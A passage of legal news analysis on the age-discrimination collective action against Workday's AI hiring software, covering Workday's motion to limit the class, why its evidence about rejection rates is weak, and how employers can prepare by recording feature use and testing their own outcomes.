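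By 10 November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. That day, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse wider class actions that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of those who joined, and that each employer chose which features to switch on. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't.

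That comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so the same outcomes could occur even if the software was unbiased. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications advanced at employers that used the features. Workday says the data the applicants obtained doesn't include ages, so their expert couldn't make this comparison.

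Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminated. Even if Workday wins, employers could face claims over their own decisions. An employer can prepare by recording which features were on and which applicants they scored, even where no law requires it to. It should also test the results on its own applicants, because it may never see the vendor's tests.
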